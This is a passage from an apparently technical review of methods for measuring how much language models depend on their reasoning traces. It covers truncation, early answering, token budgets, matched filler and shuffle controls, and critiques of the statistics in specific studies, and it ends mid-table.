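All these contrasts assume that a dose has a definite meaning, but "remove three steps" could refer to any of the 120 ways to choose three steps from ten. Suppose accuracy is 40% when the final step is removed and 90% otherwise. Removing the first three steps gives 90%, and removing the last three gives 40%. If the experimenter chooses three steps at random, 36 of the 120 choices include the final step, so the average accuracy is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%. All three results would appear on a graph as the accuracy with three steps removed.

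The solution is to include the rule for choosing steps in the definition of the dose. Epidemiologists have a suitable framework in stochastic interventions, which draw each unit's treatment from a stated probability distribution. Diaz Munoz and van der Laan (2011), in *Population Intervention Causal Effects Based on Stochastic Interventions*, defined causal effects for such policies because real policies can leave a person's exact exposure to chance. For traces, let g(S) be the probability of choosing a set S of three steps, and let Y(S) be the outcome after its removal. The average response is then

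m(3) = E[Σ g(S) Y(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets of three steps and the expectation is over questions. A different g gives a different m(3), and neither is wrong.

The rule must also cover traces that are too short for the dose. Díaz and Hejazi describe a hypothetical policy that shortens lung-cancer operations by a fixed time, but leaves an operation unchanged if the cut would make it shorter than the minimum for that kind of patient. An experimenter could similarly leave a four-step trace intact when the dose is five steps. The curve might then flatten at high doses because fewer traces are cut, even if the removed steps matter.

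The same shift can also have different effects in different populations. *A causal inference framework for spatial confounding* (2021) gives the example of an exposure that matters only above a threshold. Raising everyone's exposure slightly may have no effect where levels are far below the threshold and a large effect where they are close to it. Likewise, removing three steps may ruin the answers when traces have five steps but have little effect when they have forty. A curve measured on one set of questions may therefore not predict results on another.

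Another assumption is that the model could plausibly encounter the edited text. The corresponding condition in observational studies is positivity, which requires every kind of unit to have some chance of receiving each dose under study. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) explains that a dose-response curve requires positivity across its whole range, whereas an effect at a single dose requires it only at that dose. When positivity fails in a study of patients, the researcher has no data for some combinations of patient type and dose. An experimenter can give a language model any text, so the data can always be collected, but they may describe the model's behaviour on text it would never otherwise encounter.

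How plausible an inserted step needs to be depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* admits that no model would spontaneously write some of its insertions, such as a confident declaration that a wrong option is clearly correct. It defends the method as a stand-in for wrong steps that come from outside, such as a faulty tool result, a retrieved document or another model's reasoning. That is reasonable for an evaluator worried about tampering, but one who wants to know how a model handles its own mistakes would do better to take wrong steps from the model's other attempts at the same question. *Calibrated Bayesian Inference for Stochastic Intervention Effects* (2026) makes a similar argument for stochastic interventions, that treatment policies are often more realistic when they stay close to the way people already receive treatment.

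The experimenter also assumes that the edit changes only what it is meant to change. But replacing one number in a trace may make the trace inconsistent with the question or earlier steps, and the model may react to the inconsistency. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tried to measure this side effect in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* by making the same change in two ways.

The researchers gave Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, lists of facts about invented names. To answer a question, it had to follow a chain of two to six facts and write down each intermediate name. The researchers changed one of these names to another that led to a known, different answer. In the text version, they typed in the new name and let the model continue. In the other version, they left the text alone and used activation patching, replacing activations in the run with those from another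 run in which the model had written the new name itself.

The text edit led to the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases, and the patch in 76.9%. Among items tested both ways, 111 switched only after the text edit and 14 only after the patch. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how often the content of a written step affects the answer, partly because the model may be rereading a transcript that the edit made inconsistent.

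The patch may instead understate the effect. The researchers replaced activations at only one layer, so later tokens could still draw on the original name from the layers below. They also had to truncate some replacements when the two names differed in length. To check the method, they patched the underlying fact in the prompt and had the model write a whole new trace. This produced the predicted answer in only 83% of cases, so the upper limit of their patching method is below the 88.2% from text edits. The experiment shows that the two ways of changing a name are not equivalent, but it doesn't establish which measures the effect more accurately.

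### Necessity and sufficiency

Evaluators often summarise the results of an edit by calling a step necessary or sufficient. A set of steps is necessary if the model would fail without it, and sufficient if the model would succeed with it. Both concern what would happen to the same question under two conditions. Following definitions by Pearl, researchers express them as probabilities:

necessity = P(wrong without the steps, given that the answer is right with them)

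sufficiency = P(right with the steps, given that the answer is wrong without them)

Yu and colleagues apply sufficiency to a whole trace and necessity to a single step, which they replace before regenerating the rest.

A calculation or fact in a trace can be sufficient for the answer without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Suppose a trace calculates 99² + 99 + 1 by adding 9,801, 99 and 1, and then checks the result as 99 × 100 + 1. Either calculation is sufficient for the answer, 9,901, so neither is necessary while the other remains. Now suppose the question is how many years passed between the births of two obscure people, and the model has not memorized either date. Each date in the trace is necessary, but neither is sufficient alone.

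The two probabilities can also differ when the average effect is the same. Here are two invented models, each with 100 questions.

| | Right with or without the steps | Right only with them | Wrong either way | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30/90 = 33% | 30/40 = 75% |
| Model B | 10 | 30 | 60 | 30/40 = 75% | 30/90 = 33% |

The steps raise Model A's accuracy from 60% to 90% and Model B's from 10% to 40%, a gain of 30 points for each. If the steps never turn a right answer into a wrong one, they correct three quarters of Model A's failures but only a third of Model B's. An evaluator who sees only the 30-point gain can't tell the two models apart.

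Real traces often contain steps that are sufficient together but not individually necessary. Yu and colleagues scored each step using these definitions and deleted the low-scoring ones. In one version with Qwen models, grade-school mathematics traces shrank from an average of 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. On problems from the AIME, a difficult competition, the average only fell from 12.5 steps to 12.3. The procedure used the correct answers to decide which traces to prune, so the shortening is more informative than the gain in accuracy.

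Redundancy also means that removing steps and supplying them can produce very different curves for the same model and trace. If the result appears in both step 5 and step 10, accuracy may not fall until both are removed, so the removal curve starts with a plateau. When steps are added to an empty trace, either one may be enough to restore full accuracy, so the supply curve starts with a jump.

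## Cutting the reasoning short

The simplest way to supply a trace by degrees is truncation, which means cutting a finished trace at some point and asking for the answer immediately. A basic experiment has four stages:

1. The model answers a question after writing a full trace, and the experimenter saves both.
2. The experimenter splits the trace into steps, usually sentences, and makes a series of partial traces: no steps, the first step, the first two steps, and so on.
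3. The model receives each partial trace and has to answer without writing any more reasoning.
4. The experimenter compares each forced answer with the answer from the full trace, then averages the matches over many questions.

Scoring the forced answers against the model's own final answer gives a match curve, which shows when the model arrives at that answer, right or wrong. Scoring them against the correct answer gives an accuracy curve. If a trace leads the model from a right answer to a wrong one, the match curve rises while the accuracy curve falls.

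The third stage takes some care because a reasoning model will normally keep reasoning. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes two ways to prevent this. The first is to send a new request with the model's reasoning mode switched off, quote the partial trace as the model's own reasoning so far, and allow at most 48 tokens for the reply. The second is to put the partial trace where the model normally writes its reasoning, insert the marker that ends the reasoning, and start the answer line. The model then has only four tokens to complete the answer, as if it had just finished reasoning.

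### The early-answering experiment

Lanham and colleagues ran this experiment in 2023 under the name "early answering". They used eight multiple-choice tasks and collected 100 traces for each question from their 175-billion-parameter assistant. The traces were short by current standards, averaging four sentences, and 89% had three to six. They cut each trace after every sentence, then summarised the match curve for each task by the area over it.

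In an invented example, a baker makes 6 trays of 14 rolls, sells three quarters of them and gives away 5. Asked how many are left, the model writes four sentences of reasoning and answers 16. The experimenter then cuts the reasoning short at different points and asks for an immediate answer ten times at each one.

| Text supplied after the question | Forced answers of 16 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
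| "Six trays of 14 make 84 rolls." | 40% |
| The above and "Three quarters of 84 is 63." | 90% |
| The above and "That leaves 21." | 100% |
| The above and "Giving away 5 leaves 16." | 100% |

Each sentence is a quarter of the trace. If straight lines join the points, the area under each quarter of the curve is 0.25 times the average of its two ends:

area under the curve = 0.25 × (0.30 + 0.65 + 0.95 + 1.00) = 0.725

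area over the curve = 1 − 0.725 = 0.275

An area of zero means the answer didn't change at any cut. The area grows when fewer answers match at the start or when the matches come later. It can't replace the curve, because curves with different shapes can have the same area. For example, a straight rise from 45% to 100% also gives 0.275.

One sentence is a third of a three-sentence trace but a sixth of a six-sentence one, so Lanham and colleagues calculated a separate area for each trace length. They then averaged the areas, weighting each by the share of traces with that length.

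| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% | 2.7 |
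| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% | 2.3 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% | 0.8 |

On AQuA, the trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, and few answers forced before the last two steps matched the final one. On the three science tasks, the trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time. The researchers took a small area as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, because the model had stopped updating its answer.

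They also noted that the area was only weakly related to how much the trace improved accuracy. The correlation across all eight tasks is 0.72, but it falls to −0.10 without AQuA. LogiQA has the second-largest area and almost no gain in accuracy, so its traces changed many answers without making many more of them right. Some of those changes may have little to do with the reasoning, because a model that gives two options nearly equal probability can switch between them after almost any change to the text. This model got fewer than half of the LogiQA questions right, so it may often have been that uncertain.

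To study the effect of model size, Lanham and colleagues compared only the two ends of the curve, the answers with no trace and with the full trace. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. They concluded that larger, more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

### The accuracy objection

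That conclusion needs caution because a model's accuracy can limit how often the trace changes its answer. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without a trace. It must therefore have given the same correct answer both times on at least 92% of questions, so the trace could not have changed more than 8% of the answers, however the model used it. On AQuA, where the accuracies were 28% and 43%, there is no such limit. Two models can therefore score differently on this test only because one answers more questions correctly without a trace.

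Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, compared answers given with no trace and with a full trace in three families of open models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Some of the smallest models gave the same answer with and without a trace because they favoured one letter, such as A, whatever the question. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the answer options and measured how often the model still picked the same letter without a trace. They then divided the original rate of matching answers by this figure.

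A straight-line relationship with accuracy explained only 2.5% of the variation in match rates before the correction and 74% after it. Bentham and colleagues argued that a measure this close to accuracy is too crude to assess faithfulness, because every accurate model's reasoning would count as unfaithful almost by definition.

However, the correction helps create this relationship. Suppose every question has four options. A model that always picks A has a match rate of 100% and also picks the same letter after every shuffle, so its corrected score is 1. A model that recognises the right answer by its content might match 90% of the time, but after a shuffle that answer keeps its letter only about a quarter of the time, so the model's corrected score is 0.90 / 0.25 = 3.6. Dividing removes the effect of favouring a letter, but also raises the score of any model that chooses by content, as accurate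 models do. The 74% is therefore weaker evidence against the original measure than it appears.

The letter bias doesn't fully explain the trend with model size either. Within the Llama 2 family, larger models changed their answers less often both before and after correcting for this bias.

A measure of reliance can reasonably depend on accuracy, because a model that can answer a question without its trace needs the trace less on that question. This dependence makes models harder to compare, though. A small area may mean that a model rarely needs its trace, or that it makes little use of the trace even when it can't answer without it. Testing only questions that the model gets wrong without a trace rules out the first explanation.

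### Answers that settle before the trace ends

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used this restriction in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, keeping only traces for questions that the model got wrong without reasoning and for which the full trace made it much more confident of the correct answer. They tested three open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B, on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. After each sentence of a trace, they ended the reasoning, made the model answer, and recorded its answer and its confidence, meaning the probability of its preferred answer.

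Confidence tended to rise in one jump. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the largest increase in a gpt-oss-20b trace was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The researchers called the sentence with the largest increase the commitment boundary. Every trace has a boundary under this definition, even if confidence rises gradually, so the evidence for a sudden change is the 4.6 ratio.

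The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. Gemma-4 reached it after 13–23% of the tokens, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The text before the boundary often contained other confident guesses that the model later dropped, and traces with such guesses were more than twice as long as those without. After the boundary, confidence in the final answer stayed high, even though the models often questioned or rechecked it.

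*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports that on yes-or-no questions, the model's preference generally settled before the answer could be read in the text. The boundary may therefore come earlier than the sentence in which the model first writes down its result.

Text after the boundary may still affect the answer when it is present. To test this, Scalena and colleagues took gpt-oss-20b's traces for problems from the 2025 AIME competition, changed numbers in them by one to five, and then forced an answer. In one condition, they cut the trace at the boundary and changed numbers in the part that remained. In the other, they kept the whole trace and changed only numbers after the boundary.

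| Share of numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The researchers concluded that the later text has little to no influence on the answer. The 72% figure doesn't support such a strong claim, because more than a quarter of the answers changed when half of the later numbers were wrong. The model may have copied an altered restatement of its result, or it may have responded to the contradiction. Either way, removing text can leave a model's answer unchanged even if altering that text would change it.

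The comparison between the two columns is also uneven. The model could still read the intact earlier reasoning when the later numbers were wrong, but it had no second copy of the correct figures when the earlier numbers were wrong, because the researchers had removed the later text. This probably explains some of the difference. A fairer test would change the earlier numbers and leave the later text in place.

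Scalena and colleagues also trained a small classifier to detect from activations that the answer had settled, then stopped the reasoning there. On MATH-500, stopping at the first signal saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the full accuracy, while waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. The researchers warn against calling the later text useless. Forcing an answer makes the model commit to one when it might have kept reasoning. The later text may also have uses that forcing an answer doesn't detect, such as adjusting the model's confidence or preparing for follow-up questions.

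Whether answers settle early may also depend on how settling is defined. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts an answer as settled only if the forced answer is correct at that cut and at every later one. By this standard, answers settled near the end of the trace. The models often answered correctly from the question alone, then became less accurate partway through, so their early correct answers didn't count. Scalena and colleagues would not have seen this pattern, because they excluded questions that the model could answer without a trace. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so the definition may not fully explain the disagreement.

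### Capping the token budget

Studies of cost and speed usually shorten the reasoning as the model writes it, either by capping the number of tokens or by asking the model to be brief. Unlike truncation, either method may give the model a different dose of reasoning from the one the experimenter assigned.

| Method | What the experimenter controls | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Truncate a finished trace | The exact text supplied | Nothing about the dose |
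| Cap the tokens | The most that the model can write | The model may finish early, adapt if it knows about the cap, or run out before answering |
| Ask for brief reasoning | The wording of the request | The model may write more or less than requested, and may reason differently |

Reasoning can look harmful when a model runs out of tokens before answering. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B grade-school mathematics problems with a single token limit for both the reasoning and the answer. At 256 tokens, 98.6% of its reasoning attempts hit the limit, and accuracy was 18.0%. With reasoning switched off, it scored 87.5%.

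At 512 tokens, 37.4% of attempts finished, and 99.0% of those were right. Of the attempts that the limit cut off, only 31.8% were right, even though the researchers' program searched the unfinished text for a usable number. Overall accuracy is the weighted average of the two groups:

0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%

The calculation shows that most of the errors came from unfinished attempts. Those attempts might not have matched the 99.0% even with more tokens, since problems with short solutions are probably easier. The solution is to give the answer its own token budget. On harder problems that Qwen3-8B had not resolved in a first attempt without reasoning, Nie and colleagues passed the unfinished trace to a separate answering stage. This raised accuracy by 25.4 percentage points over a system in which the reasoning and the answer shared one token limit.

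A cap can also distort comparisons between models. *ThinkBit* (2026) compares compressed versions of Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500. With a limit of 32,000 tokens and no forced answer, one version scored 39.0% and another 27.8%. When the experimenters stopped the reasoning after 16,000 tokens and asked for an answer, the scores were 41.0% and 41.4%. The first version had led only because it finished more of its traces. The uncompressed model's score rose from 74.2% with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 90.0% with 16,000. This is better evidence that the extra reasoning helped, because the model had to answer at every budget.

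The same problem affects a result from Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*. They gave AIME problems to four models and measured how many tokens each normally used under several conditions, including ordinary reasoning and no written reasoning. They then capped each condition at 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of its usual length. With the 50% cap, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 53% without written reasoning and 17% with it. With the 30% cap, the scores were 47% and 7%. The researchers suggest that incomplete reasoning actively misleads models, leaving them in an inconsistent state from which they produce wrong answers.

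That explanation requires the model to have given an answer. Su and colleagues scored each attempt by whether its final answer exactly matched the correct one, so an attempt with no answer would count as wrong, just like one with a misleading trace. They do not describe a separate step to force an answer from a capped trace, or report how many attempts hit the cap before answering. With reasoning capped at 10% of its usual length, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 scored 0%, as would be expected if they never reached an answer.

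The caps also make the comparison uneven. An answer without reasoning is short and may still fit within half its usual length, but a long trace normally gives its answer at the end, where the cap cuts it off. The 17% may come mostly from problems on which DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote unusually short traces. The scores are consistent with a set of only 30 problems, where 53% and 17% would be 16 and 5 correct answers.

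Su and colleagues' result shows that a deployed system with a tight token limit may do better without reasoning. It doesn't show that half a trace is worse than none. To test that, they would need to stop each trace at the cap, force an answer and compare the accuracy with the no-reasoning score. If accuracy were still near 17%, the traces would probably be misleading the model or disrupting it. A control of the same length could help separate these explanations.

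A model forced to stop reasoning and answer also needs enough tokens to write the answer. In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a 512-token limit cut off every attempt by Qwen3-14B at one task. Ending the reasoning at 512 tokens and allowing 1,500 more for the answer raised the share of readable answers by 53 to 78 percentage points across three tasks. This changed both the stopping rule and the total token budget, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

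### Asking for shorter or longer reasoning

An instruction such as "use three steps" gives the experimenter even less control than a cap. In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) gave seven models five instructions about how long to reason. The 31 questions in the main set, such as forecasts without a reliable basis, had no determinable answer, and the models got credit for choosing "cannot be determined". A pilot measured how many steps each instruction produced in one small model, Mistral-7B.

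| Instruction | Average steps in the pilot | Accuracy in the main study |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | 77.1% |
| Three steps or fewer | 5 | 66.5% |
| About seven steps | 10 | 64.7% |
| About fifteen steps | 15 | 64.4% |
| Step by step, no limit | 7 | 62.1% |

Mistral-7B exceeded the three-step limit, and with no limit it wrote fewer steps than when asked for fifteen. The instructions therefore do not rank the conditions by dose, the number of steps the model wrote.

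Clinical trials have the same problem when patients don't take the drug they were assigned. The standard response is an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares the groups as assigned, whatever the patients took. Applied to reasoning, this analysis estimates the effect of the instruction, including any change in the style or content of the trace. That effect is relevant to a developer choosing a prompt, but it isn't the effect of an extra reasoning step.

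Bogdan's main analysis compared the direct instruction with the other four combined. Asking for reasoning lowered accuracy on the undeterminable questions by an estimated 17.3 points (95% credible interval 7.7 to 25.5), but accuracy barely changed on 14 control questions with definite answers. The effect on the undeterminable questions was clear in three Qwen models but reversed in the smallest model, Phi-3.5. In a stricter analysis that let the effect of the instructions vary by question, the probability that reasoning did more harm on the undeterminable questions than on the controls fell to 93.5%, just below the study's 95% threshold.

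The result reversed when Bogdan replaced the assigned instruction with the number of steps the models actually wrote. The coefficient comparing the effect on undeterminable questions with the effect on controls went from −0.69 to +0.42. The two coefficients use different units, so only their signs are comparable. The positive sign would suggest that longer reasoning helps on undeterminable questions, but Bogdan rejects that reading because the models determined the number of steps, which brings back the confounding that random assignment had removed.

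An instrumental-variable analysis is meant to estimate the effect of the steps themselves, using only the differences in step count that the random instructions caused. Suppose one instruction produces an average of 5 steps and 66% accuracy, and another produces an average of 15 steps and 62% accuracy. The intention-to-treat effect is −4 percentage points, and dividing it by the 10 additional steps gives −0.4 points per step. When Bogdan ran this analysis, the coefficient became negative again, at −0.53.

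The division is valid only if the instruction affects accuracy solely by changing the number of steps. This is doubtful because the fifteen-step prompt also told models to consider multiple angles, and the direct prompt told them to write nothing but the answer. Accuracy also doesn't seem to fall steadily with each step. It fell by 10.6 points between the direct answer and the three-step instruction, but by only about 2 more points between three steps and fifteen. A single effect per step is a poor summary because most of the loss came with the switch to written reasoning.

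Instructions can also specify doses that are too small to deliver. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) asked six models to solve 100 programming tasks, then requested 10% to 100% more reasoning steps on tasks a model had failed and progressively fewer on tasks it had solved. Cuts of 10–30% often preserved success on standard tasks, but on hard ones most models failed after a cut of only 10%. Requesting more steps turned some failures into successes, though the benefit didn't grow steadily with the number of steps.

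The traces averaged about six steps, so a 10% cut is roughly half a step. In practice, a model can only drop a whole step or none, so requests for cuts of 10% and 20% may produce the same trace. The results for hard tasks also rest on very little data, because each model had solved only two to five of the 14.

The way Xue and colleagues selected the tasks could also make the number of steps seem to matter when it doesn't. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, regardless of how many steps it writes. If the experimenters rerun only its failures with more steps, about half will succeed, and the extra steps will appear to have helped. Likewise, if they rerun only its successes with fewer steps, about half will fail, and the cut will appear to have done harm. Rerunning the same tasks with the original number of steps would show how many of these changes would have happened anyway.

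## Controls that separate lost content from disruption

Truncating a trace or replacing it with other text removes content, but also changes the length, style and vocabulary of the text before the answer. Any of these changes can affect the answer. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when dots replace half of a trace, the model may have needed the missing half, or it may have been disrupted by the dots.

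A matched control helps to separate the two. For a reasoning trace, it is text of the same length that supplies none of the content under test. Let the dose d be the share of the trace that the model receives. The content effect at that dose is

C(d) = m_real(d) − m_control(d),

where m_real(d) is the average response to the real prefix, meaning the trace up to that point, and m_control(d) is the average response to control text of the same length. If m_none is the average response with no trace, the total effect of the prefix has two parts:

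m_real(d) − m_none = C(d) + [m_control(d) − m_none].

The part in brackets is the effect of the control text. It is negative if irrelevant text disrupts the model, and positive if the extra length or a familiar style helps. For example, accuracy might be 40% with no trace, 55% with the first half of the trace and 30% with irrelevant text of the same length. The content effect of the half trace is then 25 points, but accuracy rises only 15 points above the no-trace level because disruption lowers it by 10. Activations and tool results need different controls, but the subtraction is the same.

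### Real traces against three controls

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues made this comparison in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*. They tested three Qwen3 models and two gpt-oss models on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subject areas with up to ten options each. Each model wrote a full trace, which the researchers revealed to it a tenth at a time. At each point they ended the reasoning and measured the probability of each answer letter as the next token. For the Qwen models, they compared ending the reasoning with a sentence about limited time and with only a closing marker. The curves were similar, so the wording of the interruption probably doesn't explain the results.

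They compared each real prefix with three controls that had exactly the same number of tokens.

| Control | What the model receives | What matches the real prefix | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary | Length | Vocabulary, style and content |
| Swap | The opening of a trace for another question | Length and style of reasoning | Subject and argument |
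| Shuffle | The prefix's own tokens in random order | Length and vocabulary | Order, and so every sentence and calculation |

Accuracy generally rose as the models received more of their real traces. Across both benchmarks, full traces raised accuracy by 18.1 to 33.1 percentage points compared with no trace. Against the same baseline, random tokens changed accuracy by −3.9 to +4.2 points, another question's trace by −18.4 to +3.0, and shuffled tokens by +0.3 to +10.8. The table gives the MMLU-Pro results, with changes in percentage points.

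| Model | Accuracy with no trace | Full trace | Random | Swap | Shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.4% | +29.2 | −0.3 | −6.2 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | +18.1 | +0.7 | −7.2 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.4% | +26.2 | −0.8 | −14.1 | +6.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5% | +32.1 | −1.0 | −18.4 | +10.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.4% | +33.1 | −1.6 | −13.3 | +10.8 |

The full trace beat all three controls for every model on both benchmarks, which is strong evidence that the trace's content matters. The near-zero results for random tokens may mean that extra length does nothing, or that a small benefit from extra computation cancels a small harm from reading nonsense.

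The content effect is also an average over questions. On 7–11% of GPQA Diamond questions and 4–5% of MMLU-Pro questions, the full trace turned a right answer into a wrong one.

### Why another question's trace is not a placebo

In a drug trial, a placebo looks like the treatment but has no active ingredient, whereas an active comparator is another drug with its own effects. A trace for another question is like an active comparator because its arguments and conclusions can mislead the model. The choice of control therefore has a large effect on the estimate, as the results for gpt-oss-20b on MMLU-Pro show.

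| Control | Accuracy with the control | Content effect | Effect of the control text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 41.5% | 33.1 points | −1.0 |
| Swap | 24.1% | 50.5 points | −18.4 |
| Shuffle | 53.0% | 21.6 points | +10.5 |

In each row, the last two columns sum to the 32.1 points that the full trace adds. The content effect is more than twice as large with the swap control as with the shuffle control, although the model and its traces are the same.

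The 50.5 points are the difference between the model reading its own trace and reading a borrowed one. That could be useful to a developer whose system might mix up traces. But it overestimates what the model loses when its trace disappears, because it includes the harm done by the borrowed trace.

Part of that harm may come from copied answer letters. A letter copied from an unrelated trace would be right about one time in ten on questions with ten options, and one time in four on questions with four. This fits the smaller losses on GPQA Diamond, which has four options and where the worst result for a swapped trace was −5.7 points. Counting how often the model gives the borrowed trace's answer would test this. The researchers also made each swapped trace by cutting a trace at least as long as the original down to the same length, so unlike a full trace, it often stops before its conclusion.

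The shuffle control leaves some of the content intact. If the right option appears twenty times in a trace, it also appears twenty times in the shuffled version. Subtracting the shuffled result from the original result therefore measures the value of the tokens' order, which is only part of the value of the content.

### Formatting, length and wrong traces

A control can't remove a formatting effect that occurs only in the real trace. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell sharply between 90% and 100% of the trace. Ballon and colleagues linked this drop to the LaTeX command \boxed{}, which draws a box around a final answer and appeared in 27% of the cases. On MMLU-Pro, the model chose option A in 68.3% of the cases with \boxed{} and 11.4% of the others. Its accuracy was 33.6% in the cases with the command and 71.6% in those without it.

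The model was probably about to write the command when the researchers expected a letter. With the full trace, it put 25.5% of its probability on tokens that were not answer letters, and the researchers scored the most probable letter. If the boxed cases had been as accurate as the others, overall accuracy would have been 71.6% instead of 61.1%, although those questions may also have been harder. The researchers therefore probably underestimated the content effect for Qwen3-8B. Letting the model write its whole answer before scoring it would avoid the problem.

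Accuracy was lower on longer traces in every model and on both benchmarks, probably because harder questions draw longer traces. Experimenters should therefore match the length of the control to each question. A fixed 2,000-token control would be too long for many easy questions and too short for many hard ones.

In another experiment, the researchers gave stronger models partial traces that had led a weaker model to a wrong answer. When gpt-oss-120b had to answer MMLU-Pro questions immediately after reading such traces from gpt-oss-20b, it was right 17.7% of the time and repeated the smaller model's answer 50.9% of the time. When it could reason further first, the figures were 61.1% and 23.9%. The traces seem to have misled the larger model, but they came only from questions that the smaller model had got wrong, and the larger model might have made many of the same mistakes without them.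 Testing it on those questions with no trace would provide a baseline.

### Filler tokens

The oldest control for length is filler, such as the strings of dots that Lanham and colleagues used in 2023. They lengthened the strings five tokens at a time, from zero to the length of the longest of 100 traces for the question, which produced a dose-response curve for length alone. The dots never improved accuracy, and long strings slightly lowered it on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA. The researchers suggested that such long strings may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

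Evaluators have since used filler to score reliance on the trace, by replacing the trace with dots and measuring the share of answers that change. *CASE* (2026) computes this share over 500 samples and treats a higher share as stronger reliance. But the score counts both answers that change because the model lost content it needed and answers that change because the dots disrupted it.

Zaman and Srivastava used a single set of three dots as filler in their hint experiments because they consider non-repeating filler more reliable. This avoids a long, unnatural string of repeated dots, but the filler no longer matches the length of the trace. Using it is close to deleting the trace, so it can't separate the effect of content from the effect of length.

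The same researchers had examined repeated filler as a measure of faithfulness in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025). They gave models false facts that led to the same answer for different reasons. For example, a model told that Rihanna is a researcher and a model told that she is a lawyer should both deny that she is a singer. For the first model, an explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful and one that calls her a lawyer is not. A good measure should score the faithful explanation higher, which guessing would do half the time.

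They replaced every character of the explanation with dots and measured how much the probability of the answer changed. On fact-checking questions, this measure ranked the faithful explanation higher 82% of the time with Qwen2.5-7B but only 28% of the time with Gemma-2-9B. They warn that truncated explanations may be so unusual that the model reacts to the damage as well as to the missing content, and dots could have the same effect. The result suggests that filler scores from different models are hard to compare, but because the test concerns faithfulness, it doesn't show that filler fails as a measure of reliance.

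### A filler test with three conditions

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) used filler to check a truncation test. They gave Qwen3-8B transcripts of group conversations and asked it to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. They recorded its decision with the full trace, with the first half of the trace, and with neutral filler matched for length. The decision differed from the full-trace decision in 27.7% of cases with half the trace and in 40.3% with filler.

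The reason seems to be that the model has a strong default towards speaking. With reasoning off, it spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% with reasoning on. Nearly all the decisions that changed in the experiment changed from silence to speaking. Mendi and Bent conclude that disrupting the format of the reasoning pushes the model back to this default, so a raw truncation score overstates how much the model relies on the content. They take the 12.6-point gap between the two conditions as the effect of the content that remained.

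The paper gives two descriptions of what the filler replaced, and the meaning of the gap depends on which is correct. If filler replaced only the missing half of the trace, both conditions contain the same real text, so the gap measures the effect of adding filler. If it replaced the whole trace, the gap reflects the real half, but the two texts also differ in length. Filler half as long as the trace would be a proper control for the half trace.

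The high rate of change with filler is compatible with the small effect of random tokens in the study by Ballon and colleagues, because the baselines differ. Mendi and Bent compare filler with the full trace, while Ballon and colleagues' small effect is relative to no trace. Compared with the full trace, random tokens also had a large effect, lowering gpt-oss-20b's MMLU-Pro score by 33.1 points.

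Training on a measure that has no control can cause problems. Mendi and Bent trained the model with a bonus for correct decisions that changed when they truncated the trace. After training, the gap between filler and half a trace was 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points in three runs, no higher than the 12.6 points before training. They suggest that a model can earn this bonus by depending on the presence of a trace without depending more on its content. When they rewarded correctness alone, without the bonus, the gap was 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points. Three runs per reward are too few to show a difference between the rewards, given how much the runs varied.

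### How much survives shuffling

In the Ballon experiment, shuffled tokens kept about a quarter to a third of the full trace's benefit on MMLU-Pro. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (Wang and Wei, 2026) found that shuffled words can keep much more of that benefit. One model wrote a trace, and the same model or another one read it and answered. The researchers shuffled single words, blocks of several words or whole sentences, so the dose was the amount of order they destroyed. The table shows the results for one pair of models on MMLU-Pro.

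| Text supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
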